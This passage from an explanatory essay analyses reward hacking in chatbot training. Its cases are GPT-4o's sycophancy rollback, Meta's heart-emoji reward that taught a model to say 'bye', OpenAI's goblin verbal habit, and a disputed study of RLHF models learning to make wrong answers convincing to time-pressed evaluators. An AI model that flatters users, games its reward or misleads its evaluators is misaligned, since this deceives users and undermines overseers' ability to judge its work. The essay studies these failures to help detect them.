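| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
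| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Test for flattery | | None in the launch process |

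OpenAI had to choose between the metrics and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because trial users liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the right problem before launch.

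The rollback also restored a version from late March that was too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he criticized "the last couple of" updates. A trial that compares each version only with the one before it can miss such gradual drift.

### Why the user trial was not an independent check

A reward model trained on thumbs-up data can mispredict what users will approve of, or it can predict their approval correctly when they approve of the wrong things. A user trial can reveal only the first problem, because it measures the same approval that the model was trained to predict.

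Flattery then works like the judge's favourite phrase in the earlier two-run example. It raises approval in both the reward and the trial while quality falls. Adding a million users would make the estimate of approval more precise but would not remove the effect of flattery.

Meta ran into this problem in a live experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to an answer with a heart emoji. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on this reward, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. The researchers then trained three policies that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

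| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The policy with the highest weight won the trial, although it was the least helpful and had begun to end conversations for no reason. It had learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart as they leave.

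The farewells explain little of the gain, however. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that ratio held in the trial, the extra farewells would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which is harder to classify as a hack. Filtering out the word "bye" would have made the problem less visible but left most of the effect in place.

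Averages can also hide harm. If approval rises from 70% to 75% in 95% of conversations but falls from 70% to 30% in the 5% where people ask about serious personal decisions, overall approval still rises to almost 73%.

User trials can work well when the reward comes from a different source. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained with reward models that learned preferences between answers. A reward model based on user traffic rated the twelfth version higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50–65%. But in the live trial, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, based on internal traffic, had rated the new version higher in only 43.7% of comparisons.

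The developers compared successful and failed versions and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They also decided against using predicted thumbs-up as a direct training reward, because users tended to click the button at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and seldom clicked it for useful clarifying questions. Engagement is also a proxy, so a chatbot that kept people talking against their own interests could pass this trial.

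### Expert testers as detectors

OpenAI's testers knew things that the trial did not measure. They were familiar with earlier versions of the model and with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. They were also judging the chatbot as part of their job. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. Someone who has just described a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, while someone else would be more likely to notice the flattery.

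However, "slightly off" is a vague complaint, and nobody has published the false-alarm rate for such complaints. Lambert notes that odd-feeling models are common and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers complain about 90% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Among 100 updates, they would complain about 9 bad and 18 good ones, so two complaints in three would be false alarms. At that rate, a complaint would justify an investigation but not automatically blocking the launch. In this case, OpenAI could have asked people who had not written the prompts to compare old and new answers for flattery, without knowing which was which.

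OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback:

- to treat behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good
- to give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
- to add tests for sycophancy and improve its other evaluations and user trials
- to let volunteers try some models before launch
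- to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. A user may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month, so a delayed rating should be harder to win through flattery, though it still measures approval.

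A test for flattery was feasible at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Adler drew on past work at OpenAI to argue, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, that the company should have had one too.

By August 2025, OpenAI was testing its models for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test results, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects.

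### Tracing the goblins to a reward

The second incident was less serious, but OpenAI's investigation went further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit back to one training reward. The steps would suit many other habits:

1. Notice. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words.
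2. Count. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, and the matter rested until staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.
3. Locate. The word was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".
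4. Compare paired outputs. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs for the same task that did not.
5. Find the reward. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

The third step gives a measure of how over-represented the word was. Nerdy's share of the mentions was 66.7/2.5, or about 27 times its share of the responses. The contrast with all other responses is sharper still:

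(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as an average response without that personality. A general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities. But the figure doesn't show that a reward caused them, because instructions to be playful could have produced them without any training.

Pairing outputs by task helps separate these explanations. Suppose stories usually score 0.8 and answers to tax questions 0.5, and goblins appear only in stories. Outputs with goblins would then have a higher average score even if mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward. Comparing two stories written for the same prompt removes the difference between tasks.

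The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature words scored higher, not how much higher they scored. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favour creature words about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The extra reward may still not be due to the word itself, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. Replacing the goblin with a duller noun and rescoring the answer would test this.

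### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet it also began mentioning goblins more often without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if the rate doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy responses, it might also have doubled from 0.03% to 0.06% of other responses.

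OpenAI's explanation is that the habit carried over from one condition to the other, and that reusing the model's outputs may have reinforced it. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so goblins became more frequent in rollouts. When developers used rollouts as examples for later training, the model became more likely to use the word. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

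OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had. The company also instructed Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant; The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. Several months passed between the first count and the discovery of the cause, long enough for the habit to reach another model.

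### Why the metrics were silent

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that can be traced to a particular change because they make an evaluation score collapse or a training metric spike. More frequent use of a rare word does neither. If one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, an increase of 175% brings the rate to 2.75 in 10,000. That would hardly change the average length, entropy or repetition rate of the outputs, and mentioning a goblin doesn't make a mathematical answer wrong.

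At the higher rate, a developer reading 100 random answers would have less than a 3% chance of finding a goblin. ChatGPT's users together read far more answers than any review team could, so they are good at finding rare oddities, but they can only do so after launch.

Counting how often each new version uses every word would catch the increase earlier, but many words become more or less common for harmless reasons. If a developer tracked 50,000 words and 1% of them changed noticeably with each release, it would have 500 changes to explain. An agent that reads training logs could help sort them, but someone would still have to decide that goblins are a fault and that, say, more frequent use of "perhaps" is an improvement.

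### When training makes people worse judges

People were the best detectors in both incidents, but training a model on human approval may also teach it to evade human detection. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge the outputs under time pressure.

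For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes and could consult the passage. One version of the model was trained with a reward model built for this task, and another with a general one based on votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing two simple tests. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

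| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check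 outputs could be misled in the same way.

A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They inspected the code for the reading task and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. The policy could therefore still learn to give convincing answers, but it had little chance to learn to give correct ones.

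They repeated the training with the general reward, full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from using the full passages.

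In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended their design by arguing that many developers also have to shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates busy people who cannot check a long source. That fairly describes some human feedback, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

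The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so it doesn't overturn the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers. But it suggests that the effect depends on whether the model and the reward have access to the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support for the broader concern. In its experiments, training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common.

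People could recognize flattery and goblins fairly easily once they were looking for them. A model that had learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers would be harder to recognize, and testers would need more time, access to sources, and answers they could verify.

### Over-optimization or a badly chosen reward?

Developers can stop training earlier or give a reward less weight if it is useful up to a point, but they have to replace a reward that is wrong from the start.

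The flattery incident has features of both. Lambert calls it partly ordinary over-optimization, and the thumbs-down data carried real information about bad answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff concluded they had given too much weight to the conversations that users liked. Meta's experiment suggests that the size of the weight matters, since a small weight on hearts reduced helpfulness only slightly, while a larger one led to obvious reward hacking.

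On the other hand, a signal that favours agreement may push a model towards flattery from the first training step. Lambert also faults OpenAI for training directly on user data without sufficient controls, which is a criticism of the reward itself. OpenAI has not published independent measurements of quality at successive checkpoints, which could show whether quality rose before it fell. The available evidence somewhat favours the explanation that the signal was useful but weighted too heavily, because OpenAI's description of the signal and its staff's diagnosis both support this explanation.

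For the goblins, the case for a badly chosen reward is stronger. The Nerdy reward favoured creature words across most of the audited datasets, and OpenAI removed it instead of reducing its weight. There is also a case for over-optimization, because OpenAI wanted a playful style and found a single goblin harmless or even charming. The reward may therefore have improved the personality before goblins became too frequent. But OpenAI reports no loss of quality on any task, so the incident looks more like reward hacking with little measured harm. Stopping the run earlier would have left fewer goblins, but any that remained in the outputs could still have entered the next model's training data.
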